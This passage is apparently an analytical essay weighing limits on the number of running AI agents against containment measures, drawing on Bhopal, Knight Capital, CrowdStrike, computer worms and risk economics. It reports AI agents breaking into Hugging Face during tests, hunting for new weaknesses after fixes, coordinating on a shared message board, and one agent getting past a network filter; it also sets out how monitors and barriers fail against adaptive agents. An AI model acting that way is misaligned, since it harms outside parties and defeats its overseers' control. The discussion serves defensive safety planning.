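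A reactor remains dangerous after it is stopped because radioactive decay initially produces about 6% of the heat generated at full power. Kletz points out that the layout at Three Mile Island prevented hot water from circulating without pumps, while natural circulation in newer layouts can remove 25% of full-power heat. Nuclear Engineering International describes a Swedish design in which a solution that stops the reaction flows into the core by itself if cooling fails. Renewable chip licences apply a similar idea to AI, but operators would still have to deal with any programs the agents had left running elsewhere.

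### When a smaller stock moves the risk

A plant that stores less of a chemical it buys needs smaller, more frequent deliveries. If it uses 1,000 tonnes a year, it needs 20 deliveries of 50 tonnes or 200 deliveries of 5 tonnes. If each journey has the same chance of losing its whole load, the expected amount spilled on the road is the same either way, but the smaller deliveries lead to ten times as many accidents, each a tenth as large. Workers also connect and disconnect hoses ten times as often, and road accidents may happen in places with no trained responders.

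Making the chemical where it is needed can reduce both the stock and the transport. NSPE, a society of professional engineers, describes an American plant that had received MIC in rail tank cars from 1,200 miles away. Within six months of Bhopal, the plant was making MIC on site and holding only a few pounds.

Substitution can move risk from one chemical to another. The pesticide made at Bhopal can be made without MIC, but Ayres and Rohatgi report that the industry rejected this route because it would have meant storing phosgene, another highly toxic gas. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* notes that some factories now make phosgene as they need it, so the objection may no longer be decisive.

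Companies can also cut the wrong thing. Kletz complained that they had cut employees on the principle of not having things. At Longford in Australia, Esso moved its engineers from a gas plant to headquarters 200 miles away, and the operators lost everyday contact with people who understood the process. An explosion at the plant in 1998 left the state of Victoria without natural gas for two weeks. A cap on AI copies would repeat the mistake if it counted monitoring agents along with working ones, because a manager short of capacity might then switch off the monitors first.

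A tight limit on AI copies could also move risk elsewhere. Staff might use an outside model that their employer doesn't monitor, or give each remaining agent more permissions so that it can do the work of several. An operator that lowers its limit should therefore check whether permissions or outside use have increased. Otherwise, it may mistake a fall in recorded incidents for a fall in risk.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

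*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026), an essay for the Cloud Security Alliance, compares the July attack on Hugging Face to an industrial accident whose fumes drifted over neighbours. Hugging Face had never agreed, by contract or otherwise, to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. Mogull argues that any organisation whose agents have passwords, tools and network access is running its own "small chemical plant". He recommends isolation, independent monitoring and a kill switch that works without the agent's cooperation. He doesn't suggest running fewer agents, the remedy closest to Kletz's.

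The comparison with chemical plants is weakest for the worst case. A leak can't exceed the stock, and the harm is roughly proportional to the mass released, at least for a given wind and population. The number of AI copies running at the start is a weaker limit on the harm, because copies can cooperate or start more copies. AI models are also harder to dispose of with certainty. Within three weeks of the Bhopal accident, Union Carbide had converted the plant's remaining methyl isocyanate into pesticide, which ended the danger from that stock. Deleting every known copy of a model may not end the danger, because someone may still have a file of the weights.

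Unlike chemicals, AI agents can also search for a way out. OpenAI's agents looked for a new weakness after responders had closed the old one, whereas water reached the MIC at Bhopal through whatever openings existed. Several imperfect barriers in a row give less protection against such an agent than against a gas, because the agent can keep trying each barrier and remember what worked. Mogull therefore recommends isolation that assumes the agent is hostile.

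Other lessons apply to AI with little change. Emergency protections such as scrubbers and shutdown tools can decay unnoticed while they sit idle, so operators need to test them regularly. Matching the size of a possible incident to the capacity of the response also makes sense for ordinary agents that stay on the operator's own chips. Legal thresholds could work too, but regulators would have to revise them as models improve, whereas the danger from a given amount of chlorine doesn't change.

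Kletz's question about what a plant really needs to store may be more useful for AI if operators ask it about access rather than copies. Copies start on demand, so there is little reason to keep idle ones, but companies leave passwords, network connections and shared storage in place because removing and restoring them is inconvenient. A server that agents could write to in OpenAI's July tests was one such convenience. Removing this kind of access usually takes far less work than removing copies, and it also limits what a single agent can do.

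## Lessons from trading systems, software updates and computer worms

At Bhopal, a supervisor thought a leak could wait until after a tea break. Software failures can leave people with even less time. In 2003 a computer worm infected most of the computers it could infect within ten minutes. In 2012 a trading firm took 45 minutes to build up positions that cost it over $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes. AI agents can also act faster than their operators, so these cases help show which protections work when nobody has time to investigate.

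### Knight Capital's limit without a stop

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its systems started buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the SEC, traces the fault to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The program split each large order into small ones and counted the shares traded until it had filled the large order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in its software and didn't check whether the old program still worked.

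In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old program. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the switch turned on arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old program, which no longer stopped when it should. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

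Knight had almost 90 minutes' warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any trading. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

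The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in about one second. That limit might have been too strict, because the account also held positions from ordinary business. But a limit of $200 million would still have stopped the trading in about 80 seconds. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would then have lost about $14 million instead of $460 million. Even a very loose limit can prevent most of the harm if it stops the system without waiting for a person.

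Knight's attempt to contain the failure made it worse. The company had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the problem while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began running the old program too. An AI operator who restores an earlier version of a model or its instructions could make the same mistake, so it seems safer to disconnect the agents first.

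Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that used it didn't start until 1 August. A staged release can reveal a fault only if the software is in real use during the early stages.

### What brokers must do in advance

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, well before Knight's failure. It applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges, and it requires them to:

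- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold
- block orders that appear to be mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders
- keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year
- have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. It had reviewed its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the system that sent out orders malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send out mistaken orders. OpenAI's first repair of its shared server was similarly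 narrow, since agents could still leave each other messages on it.

The rule combines a limit on money at risk with an automatic stop. A limit on the number of servers would have done little to protect Knight, because one faulty server was enough to start the losses. An AI operator could set similar limits on how many files an agent deletes, how much money it spends or how many messages it sends, and check each action against them before the agent takes it.

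The comparison works less well for harms that are hard to count. A broker can calculate its position almost immediately because every trade has a price, but nobody can immediately put a price on a password that an agent has stolen. A threshold on total harm also doesn't help if one action does most of the damage, though the operator can still forbid that action.

### Whether market-wide pauses calm trading

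Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers that pause the whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. These circuit breakers stop everyone after prices have fallen, whoever caused the fall, whereas the market access rule blocks one broker's orders before they reach an exchange.

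A market-wide pause would probably not have helped with Knight. Its trades contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, but it bought some stocks and sold others in roughly equal amounts, so the effects on an index would mostly have cancelled out.

Pauses in trading give traders time to check information and find buyers, but they may also encourage people to sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. China's experience in January 2016 fits the second possibility. Its new system paused trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the rest of the day when they fell 7%. On two of the first four days, prices fell 5%, trading paused, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the system after the fourth day.

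US markets fell 7%, enough to trigger a pause, on four days in March 2020. On three of those days the index closed lower than it had been at the pause, but it never fell as far as the second threshold, 13%. China's two thresholds were very close together, which probably gave traders more reason to sell quickly. Neither case shows whether pauses limit falls in prices, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

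An automatic pause for AI agents could have the same side effect if the agents know when it will happen. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for dangerous experiments when their budgets had nearly run out. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the threshold secret or by blocking harmful actions well before the pause.

### An update that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike sells a security program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new instructions for recognising a type of attack, and Windows computers that loaded them crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million.

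CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that connected later but didn't repair the ones that had already crashed. Many of those crashed again whenever they restarted, so people had to fix them by hand. About 99% of the company's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, more than a week later, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

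The crash came from a mismatch that had been in the program for almost five months. The new instructions made the program check a 21st piece of information, but it received only 20. CrowdStrike's tests and its four earlier updates of this kind had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program had never tried to read it. A flaw shared by many AI copies could also stay hidden until they all receive a new kind of task.

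CrowdStrike already released changes to the program itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent attack-recognition instructions to everyone immediately, to keep up with attackers.

If CrowdStrike's update crashed computers at a steady rate, about 109,000 failed each minute. Withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have left 1.1 million crashed. Sending it first to 1% of the computers that crashed would have limited the number to 85,000, provided that CrowdStrike noticed the problem before moving to the next stage. If it had planned to send the update to 1%, then 10%, then everyone, and still needed 78 minutes to react, the first stage would have had to last at least that long to keep the number to 85,000.

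| Length of each stage | Share with the update after 78 minutes | Crashed computers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | All | 8.5 million |
| 1 hour | 10% | 850,000 |
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |

Each stage of a release therefore has to last longer than the operator takes to notice a problem and respond. CrowdStrike now tests these updates on a small group, then widens the release in stages, collecting data at each stage before continuing. It can reverse an update if it detects problems, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. The company also changed the program to check how much information it has received before reading it.

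### The price of waiting for an update

Slower updates leave computers exposed to attack for longer. Suppose one update in 10,000 is as bad as the one in July 2024. Releasing every update to all computers immediately would then crash an average of 850 computers per update, while releasing it to 1% of them first would reduce this to about 9. If a break-in is as harmful as a crash, staging is worthwhile when the delay lets attackers into fewer than about 840 extra computers per update. If a break-in is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 84.

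How long each stage of a rollout should last depends on how urgent the update is. The July 2024 update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting a few hours would probably have done little harm. Waiting that long during a fast-moving attack could do much more harm than a crash, so an operator might reasonably use shorter stages.

Customers who control their own updates may wait far too long to install them. In 2001 the Code-Red worm, a program that copied itself from one web server to another, infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, although a fix for the flaw it used was already available. According to *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, it took 16 days for the flaw to be fixed on most affected computers, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

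Staged release can work for AI copies too, but the early stages would have to be larger or longer. CrowdStrike's fault crashed computers so reliably that testing the update on a handful would have revealed it. If a flaw in a new AI model appears in one copy in 1,000 each day, the operator needs about 3,000 copy-days, or 100 copies running for a month, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone also has to recognise the flaw, which is harder when an agent quietly misuses a password than when a computer crashes.

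Recovery may be easier for AI copies, because nobody has to visit thousands of offices to repair the ones on the operator's own chips.

The faulty program in this case was itself meant to protect systems. AI companies are building monitors and shutdown tools that can stop any of their agents, and a bad update to such a tool could stop all of them or leave all of them unmonitored. Operators should therefore release changes to their monitors in stages as well.

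### Slammer and the limits of human response

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It attacked computers running certain Microsoft database software, for which Microsoft had released a fix the previous year. The number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a minimum of about 75,000 infected machines and estimates that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

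Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single small packet of data. An infected computer could send copies to random addresses without waiting for a reply, at an average of about 4,000 a second. After about three minutes, the worm's traffic had filled so many network links that its growth slowed. The traffic also disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre, although Slammer carried no code designed to do damage.

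Many organisations blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. The filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. Responding in 30 minutes would not have reduced the number infected.

By the earlier growth formula, starting from a tenth as many computers would have delayed Slammer by only about 28 seconds, and Code-Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, by about two hours. Limiting the starting number therefore helps only if the extra time is long enough for a person or an automatic system to respond.

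Repairing half of the vulnerable computers halves the rate at which a worm that tries random addresses finds victims. The worm then spreads half as fast and can eventually infect only half as many computers. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is reducing the number of systems they can get into, which limits their reach rather than the number of copies.

AI copies can't yet spread the way Slammer did, because each needs far more computing power and memory than Slammer, which fit in a single packet. Misbehaviour can spread among running copies faster than the copies themselves can spread. On OpenAI's rebuilt server, the number of agents posting on the message board rose from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. That is close to Code-Red's speed, but the growth soon slowed, and the agents were joining a conversation rather than infecting each other.

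### How fast a quarantine has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (2003) studied how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code-Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable computers, with each infected computer trying ten random addresses a second. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged a defence by the infection level that 95% of runs did not exceed, because a worm that happens to find vulnerable computers early can spread much faster than average. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

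One study compared two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. If every computer used the defence, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection to contain the worm, while filtering could begin up to two hours after the outbreak started.

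The 20-minute figure is roughly how long an infected computer needed to find a victim, since it tried ten addresses a second and about one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. If defenders block each infected computer sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Filtering allows more time because defenders only have to identify the worm once to block every copy.

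Faster worms leave much less time to respond. For a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10% required blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

Gaps in coverage could matter more than reaction speed. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering at the edges of 75% of customer networks let the Code-Red-like worm infect over a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through them. But when the worm tried 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm spread through the 0.3% of routes between networks that they didn't cover.

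Operators of AI agents face the same problem if they close a shared message board but leave outside file-sharing services open. The advantage of central filtering should also apply to AI agents, since a company can check all its agents' outgoing traffic at a few points instead of relying on controls inside each agent's environment.

### Limiting new connections

In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson proposed limiting how quickly a computer can connect to new machines. An ordinary computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, whereas an infected one tries many new machines very quickly. The limit can therefore slow a worm before anyone has identified it, while hardly affecting normal work.

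Twycross and Williamson built a virus throttle, which limited how quickly a computer could connect to new machines (*Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, 2003). The computer could connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently, but to only one new machine a second. Further attempts waited in a queue. Once 100 attempts were waiting, the throttle blocked all new connections from that computer.

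The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any connections got out. An artificial worm that tried to connect to 20 new machines a second took about five seconds to stop and made five connections. In early trials on researchers' own computers, nobody reported slower network use.

The cap of one new connection a second is a quantity limit applied to a rate, and the complete block once 100 attempts are waiting is containment. The cap also exposes fast worms, because they fill the queue and ordinary use rarely does. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked this way, but nothing happened when the firm exceeded it.

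The throttle protects other computers more than the one that has it, so its value depends on how many people install it. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it infected only about half the computers in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it didn't spread. A company that runs its own agents could require a throttle for each one.

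Choosing a suitable limit for AI agents may be hard. The throttle worked because a computer in normal use rarely contacted more than one new machine a second, while Nimda tried to contact over 100 and Slammer 850. An agent preparing an attack might visit no more unfamiliar websites than one doing legitimate research, which may visit hundreds. Limits on how often an agent uses a new login or changes a new system would probably separate the two better, since most tasks don't require doing either often.

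### When the attacker can adapt

A worm designed to make only one new connection a second would never fill the queue, but it would spread much more slowly. Slowing the simulated worm in *Internet Quarantine* from ten attempts a second to one would give blacklisting about 200 minutes to work instead of 20. A limit can therefore give responders more time even if the attacker knows about it and stays within it.

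Slammer couldn't adapt. It kept sending copies of itself after it had infected nearly every vulnerable computer, which made it easy to notice. Moore and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated worm could stop at that point and lie dormant on tens of thousands of machines. They think that if Slammer had been active for only ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days. Slammer was also easy to block, because it used a type of connection that few important services needed. Blocking a worm that spread through ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

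An AI agent can look for another route when one closes, as OpenAI's agents did, and it can write a different attack for each target. Varied attacks would remove the main advantage of content filtering, which Moore and colleagues note works no better than blacklisting if every copy of a worm looks different. In their simulation of a Code-Red-like worm, the time available to respond would fall from two hours to 20 minutes. Responders to an AI incident would have to find and block each misbehaving copy individually, so the number of copies and how quickly each can reach new systems would both affect whether responders could keep up.

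## How to divide effort between limits and containment

A limit on copies sacrifices useful work every day, while containment requires a standing team but sacrifices work only when responders stop the system.

### What each approach costs

Suppose a company's agents each produce an average of $100 of value a day after computing costs, and the less useful half produces 20% of the total. Switching off that half costs $7,300 a year for each agent in the original fleet. Suppose also that containment needs a $3 million team regardless of the number of agents, that false alarms stop every agent for an hour a week, and that real incidents stop them for seven days a year. The stoppages cost about $920 per agent a year.

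| Agents | Yearly cost of switching off half | Yearly cost of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $365,000 | $3.05 million |
| 1,000 | $7.3 million | $3.9 million |
| 30,000 | $219 million | $30.5 million |

With these invented numbers, a limit and containment cost the same at about 470 agents. A smaller company may find a limit cheaper because it can't spread the cost of an on-call team over many agents. The last row probably understates the cost of containment, since three million dollars won't pay for enough people to watch 30,000 agents. Sytsma recommends that governments trying to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of groups to monitor. For a company, that favours checking all outgoing traffic at a few central points over having people read transcripts.

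A company that limits its number of agents may give up some defensive work. Managers who switch off the least profitable agents first may choose the ones that repair security flaws or do safety research, since neither brings in revenue. Meanwhile, attackers keep using as many agents as they can afford. An exemption for safety work would avoid this, but it would also have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking a safety test.

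### How one measure reduces the value of the other

Suppose a company expects to lose 800 units a year to incidents. A limit that halves the loss saves 400. If the company has already improved its response and cut the loss to a quarter, only 200 remains, and the same limit saves 100. Likewise, the improved response saves 600 on its own but only 300 if the limit is already in place.

If each measure costs 250 a year, the company does best with the response alone:

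| Measures | Expected loss | Cost of measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Limit only | 400 | 250 | 650 |
| Response only | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Both | 100 | 500 | 600 |

If ten times as much were at stake and the costs stayed the same, using both measures would be best, with a total of 1,500 compared with 2,250 for the response alone. So a company can reasonably choose one measure if it has little to lose, but it probably needs both if its agents could do great damage.

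### How a limit can make the response work

That calculation assumes that responders do equally well however many copies are running. But a team of fixed size can give each copy more attention when there are fewer. The next table again starts from an expected loss of 800, with a limit that halves the number of copies and a response that cuts the harm of any incident it handles to a quarter.

| Response | Loss without the limit | Loss with the limit | Saved by the limit |
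|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Handles every incident at either scale | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Handles half the incidents at full scale, all at half scale | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Fails at full scale, handles every incident at half scale | 800 | 100 | 700 |

In the third case, the limit prevents as much harm as it would with no response, because the responders prevent the same total harm at either scale. In the last case, the two measures reinforce each other. That could happen if, at full scale, copies spread faster than the team can remove them, but at half scale they spread more slowly than that.

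A moderate limit on the number of agents won't always make the reviewers' workload manageable. People at Anthropic see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If flags are proportional to the number of agents, the company would have to cut the number of agents from 30,000 to about 150 before people could read one in ten flagged transcripts. It seems more practical to limit only the riskiest work, such as hacking tests, to the number of agents that people can follow closely.

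### Reducing the chance of a loss or its size

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published the standard theory of this choice in 1972. They called measures that make a loss less likely "self-protection" and measures that make it smaller "self-insurance". In *The Problem of the Uninsured*, Ehrlich and Yin (2012) apply the theory to health, where exercise makes illness less likely and early detection makes it less severe. They find that the two are substitutes when the amount of insurance bought from a company is fixed, so someone who does more of one will do less of the other.

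Containment is self-insurance because it starts after the incident and can only reduce the damage. A limit on copies can be self-insurance or self-protection, depending on how the copies fail. If each incident stays within one copy, a limit makes incidents rarer, but if a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together, it only makes the failure smaller. The operator therefore can't use the theory to rank limits against containment without knowing which kind of failure to expect.

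Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Halving either the chance or the size of the loss cuts the expected loss from $100 to $50, but only halving the size lowers the worst case, from $1,000 to $500. Ehrlich and Yin conclude that, for people who dislike risk, the last dollar spent on prevention has to cut the chance of a loss by a larger percentage than the last dollar spent on reducing the loss cuts its size.

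Containment doesn't shrink the incidents that monitoring misses, so a cautious operator should give extra weight to a limit that the copies can't get around.

Substitution can also go too far when different people control the two budgets. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) describes an imaginary island that builds dikes to make floods rarer and stores food for flood years. With 6-foot dikes, a flood comes every six years, so the islanders must set aside 12 pounds of food in each of the five dry years to store 60 pounds. With 15-foot dikes, a flood comes every 11 years, and 6 pounds a year is enough. Higher dikes reduce the food set aside each year, but the dike builders may ignore that saving. If the stored food fully makes up for a flood, they see no loss left to prevent and build no dikes.

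An AI company could make a similar mistake if its product teams decide how many agents to run while its security team pays for the incidents. As the security team improves, the product teams see less reason to run fewer agents. The effect should be weaker than on the island, because no AI company can make up for every incident, but it is still a reason to make one person responsible for both budgets.

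Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that people can value at market prices, but not irreplaceable ones. A company can put a price on a week's outage, but not on a death or the publication of private medical records. A comparison in dollars will therefore tend to undervalue whichever measure prevents the harms that can't be priced.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

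Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection into prevention, response and resilience. A disaster causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone.

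The same formula works for smaller disasters. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious AI incident in a given year, a 20% chance that such an incident spreads to outsiders, and a 50% chance that the outsiders then can't recover. The chance of lasting harm is 1%. Cutting the first factor by five percentage points halves that chance to 0.5%, while cutting the second by five points lowers it only to 0.75%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing factors by how many times each can be halved rather than by how many points each can fall.

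They also expect each further improvement to cost more, which favours spreading a large budget across the factors. If the first halving of any factor costs $1 million and the second costs $2 million, spending $3 million on one factor cuts the risk to a quarter, while spending $1 million on each of the three cuts it to an eighth. With only $1 million in total, the company can do no better than halve one factor.

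Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this approach leaves out interactions between the layers, which is its main weakness for limits and containment. A limit mostly lowers the first factor, but it can also lower the second by making the response work, as in the last row of the earlier table. It can instead raise the second factor if smaller incidents are harder to notice. An operator who estimates each factor separately will miss both effects.

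As the third factor shows, neither approach covers recovery. Backups and fast password changes, like those at Hugging Face, help regardless of how many AI copies are involved or how slowly their operator reacts.

For disasters that grow step by step, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against relying on a response that the disaster could disable. They give the example of storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. An AI company should likewise keep its shutdown tools and the instructions for using them on systems that its agents can't reach.

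### Learning from errors, and errors that nobody can undo

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the accident at Three Mile Island, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) contrasts "anticipation", preventing dangers in advance, with "resilience", the ability to overcome unexpected trouble after it has happened. He argues that people can imagine endless dangers, and that guarding against all of them uses up the resources they will need for the one they failed to imagine. He accepts that leaving everything to resilience would overload it, and suggests guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms.

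Wildavsky develops the argument in his 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*. He accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but considers resilience usually better. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of several books on risk, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If only one of these is true, he still leans towards resilience.

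AI incidents seem to fail the first test, since OpenAI did not foresee the agents' message board. By Wildavsky's reasoning, the company should have put more effort into noticing problems and responding to them than into guessing what agents might do.

Wildavsky's argument is strong against long lists of specific precautions but much weaker against a simple cap on copies, because a cap, like a smaller chemical stock, doesn't depend on guessing correctly what will go wrong. He also recommended trying unknown things in small doses, much like a staged release.

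The main reply to Wildavsky is that some harm can't be undone. Short warns that environmental damage may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. People can learn by trial and error only if they can recover from the errors. If each trial has a 1% chance of unrecoverable harm, 100 trials have a 63% chance of causing it.

Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who receives them. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A company that relies on learning from incidents should therefore make sure they can hurt only the company itself. That requires isolating the models in advance and starting with small trials.

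Finally, Short reports that Wildavsky himself said backups help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the part they replace. AI copies with the same weights often won't meet this condition.

### Whether a limit would last

A measure that works in theory may not be in place when an incident happens. A limit has no visible effect when it works, so people can always argue for raising it, and more efficient models loosen it even if nobody raises it.

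Competition adds to the pressure not to adopt limits. Suppose two companies each consider a limit that would cost 20 and prevent 30 of harm, half to itself and half to the other company. A company that adopts the limit alone pays 20 to save itself 15, so it ends up 5 worse off. If both adopt it, each pays 20, avoids 30 of harm and ends up 10 better off. But each would still gain by dropping its own limit if the other kept one. Ihori and McGuire find a related problem among allied countries. If one country ends up providing all the protection, the others benefit for free and the provider gains nothing from the alliance.

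Anthropic gave up a promise of this kind on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Earlier versions of the policy, which sets the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

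The promise was about developing models, not how many copies to run, so it is only indirect evidence about limits on the number of copies. A company may find it easier to keep to a cap on its own risky tests, because the cap is less of a burden than a pause and reduces incidents that would embarrass the company. But a cap tight enough to hold back most of its research would put it at the same disadvantage as the pause.

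Readiness to contain an incident can also erode, as it did at Bhopal, and this neglect may be harder to notice than a raised quota.

### Whether anyone would stop the system

Stopping a system gets harder as more people depend on it. In the earlier example, a $10,000 pause was worthwhile if the chance of a real $1 million incident was above about 1%. If customers rely on the system for their daily work and a pause costs $500,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Responders with the same evidence would then be right to wait much longer, and the incident would grow in the meantime.

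Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence as a way of losing control by accident. This can happen even if the system doesn't resist being switched off, because people may have lost the skills to manage without it or be unable to agree to stop using it. He also argues that operators and governments can install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. Installing them early matters because customers who join later will expect occasional interruptions and can plan for them.

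A limit on an AI system's reach also makes containment less disruptive, so it is useful even if it prevents no incidents. If a hospital lets one system handle a fifth of its admissions and staff handle the rest, it can switch the system off and work more slowly for a day. If the system handles all of them, switching it off may endanger patients.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop valuable work after a public failure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. Customers could keep using existing products during the pauses, so few outsiders had a reason to object.

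The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

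The August pause is over, but it isn't clear whether the September one is. OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily by mid-October, so at least some work with tools was going on, though perhaps not with the most capable models.

It is also hard to establish how much the pauses set OpenAI back. The August pause halted one kind of training for at least two weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes that decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so OpenAI might have shelved the release even without a pause.

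Both pauses came after incidents that OpenAI already knew were serious. On 27 June, when the evidence was ambiguous, its responders let the tests continue even though no customers depended on them. Dependence is therefore not the only obstacle to stopping, and a rule that makes pausing the default would help when the obstacle is ambiguous evidence.

### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI say much more about incidents than about quantity:

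| Law | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force | Developers assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring | From December 2027 | People overseeing a system can halt it with a stop button or something similar |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they will respond to critical safety incidents, and report them within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
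| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |

The stop-button rule comes closest to requiring containment, but a July 2026 amendment postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For some products it will not apply until August 2028. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

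Reporting deadlines do little to shorten an incident because they start only after someone discovers it. The definitions also leave gaps. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. Illinois has regulated employers' use of AI since January 2026, but those rules cover discrimination and notice to workers, which have little to do with limiting copies or containing a running system.

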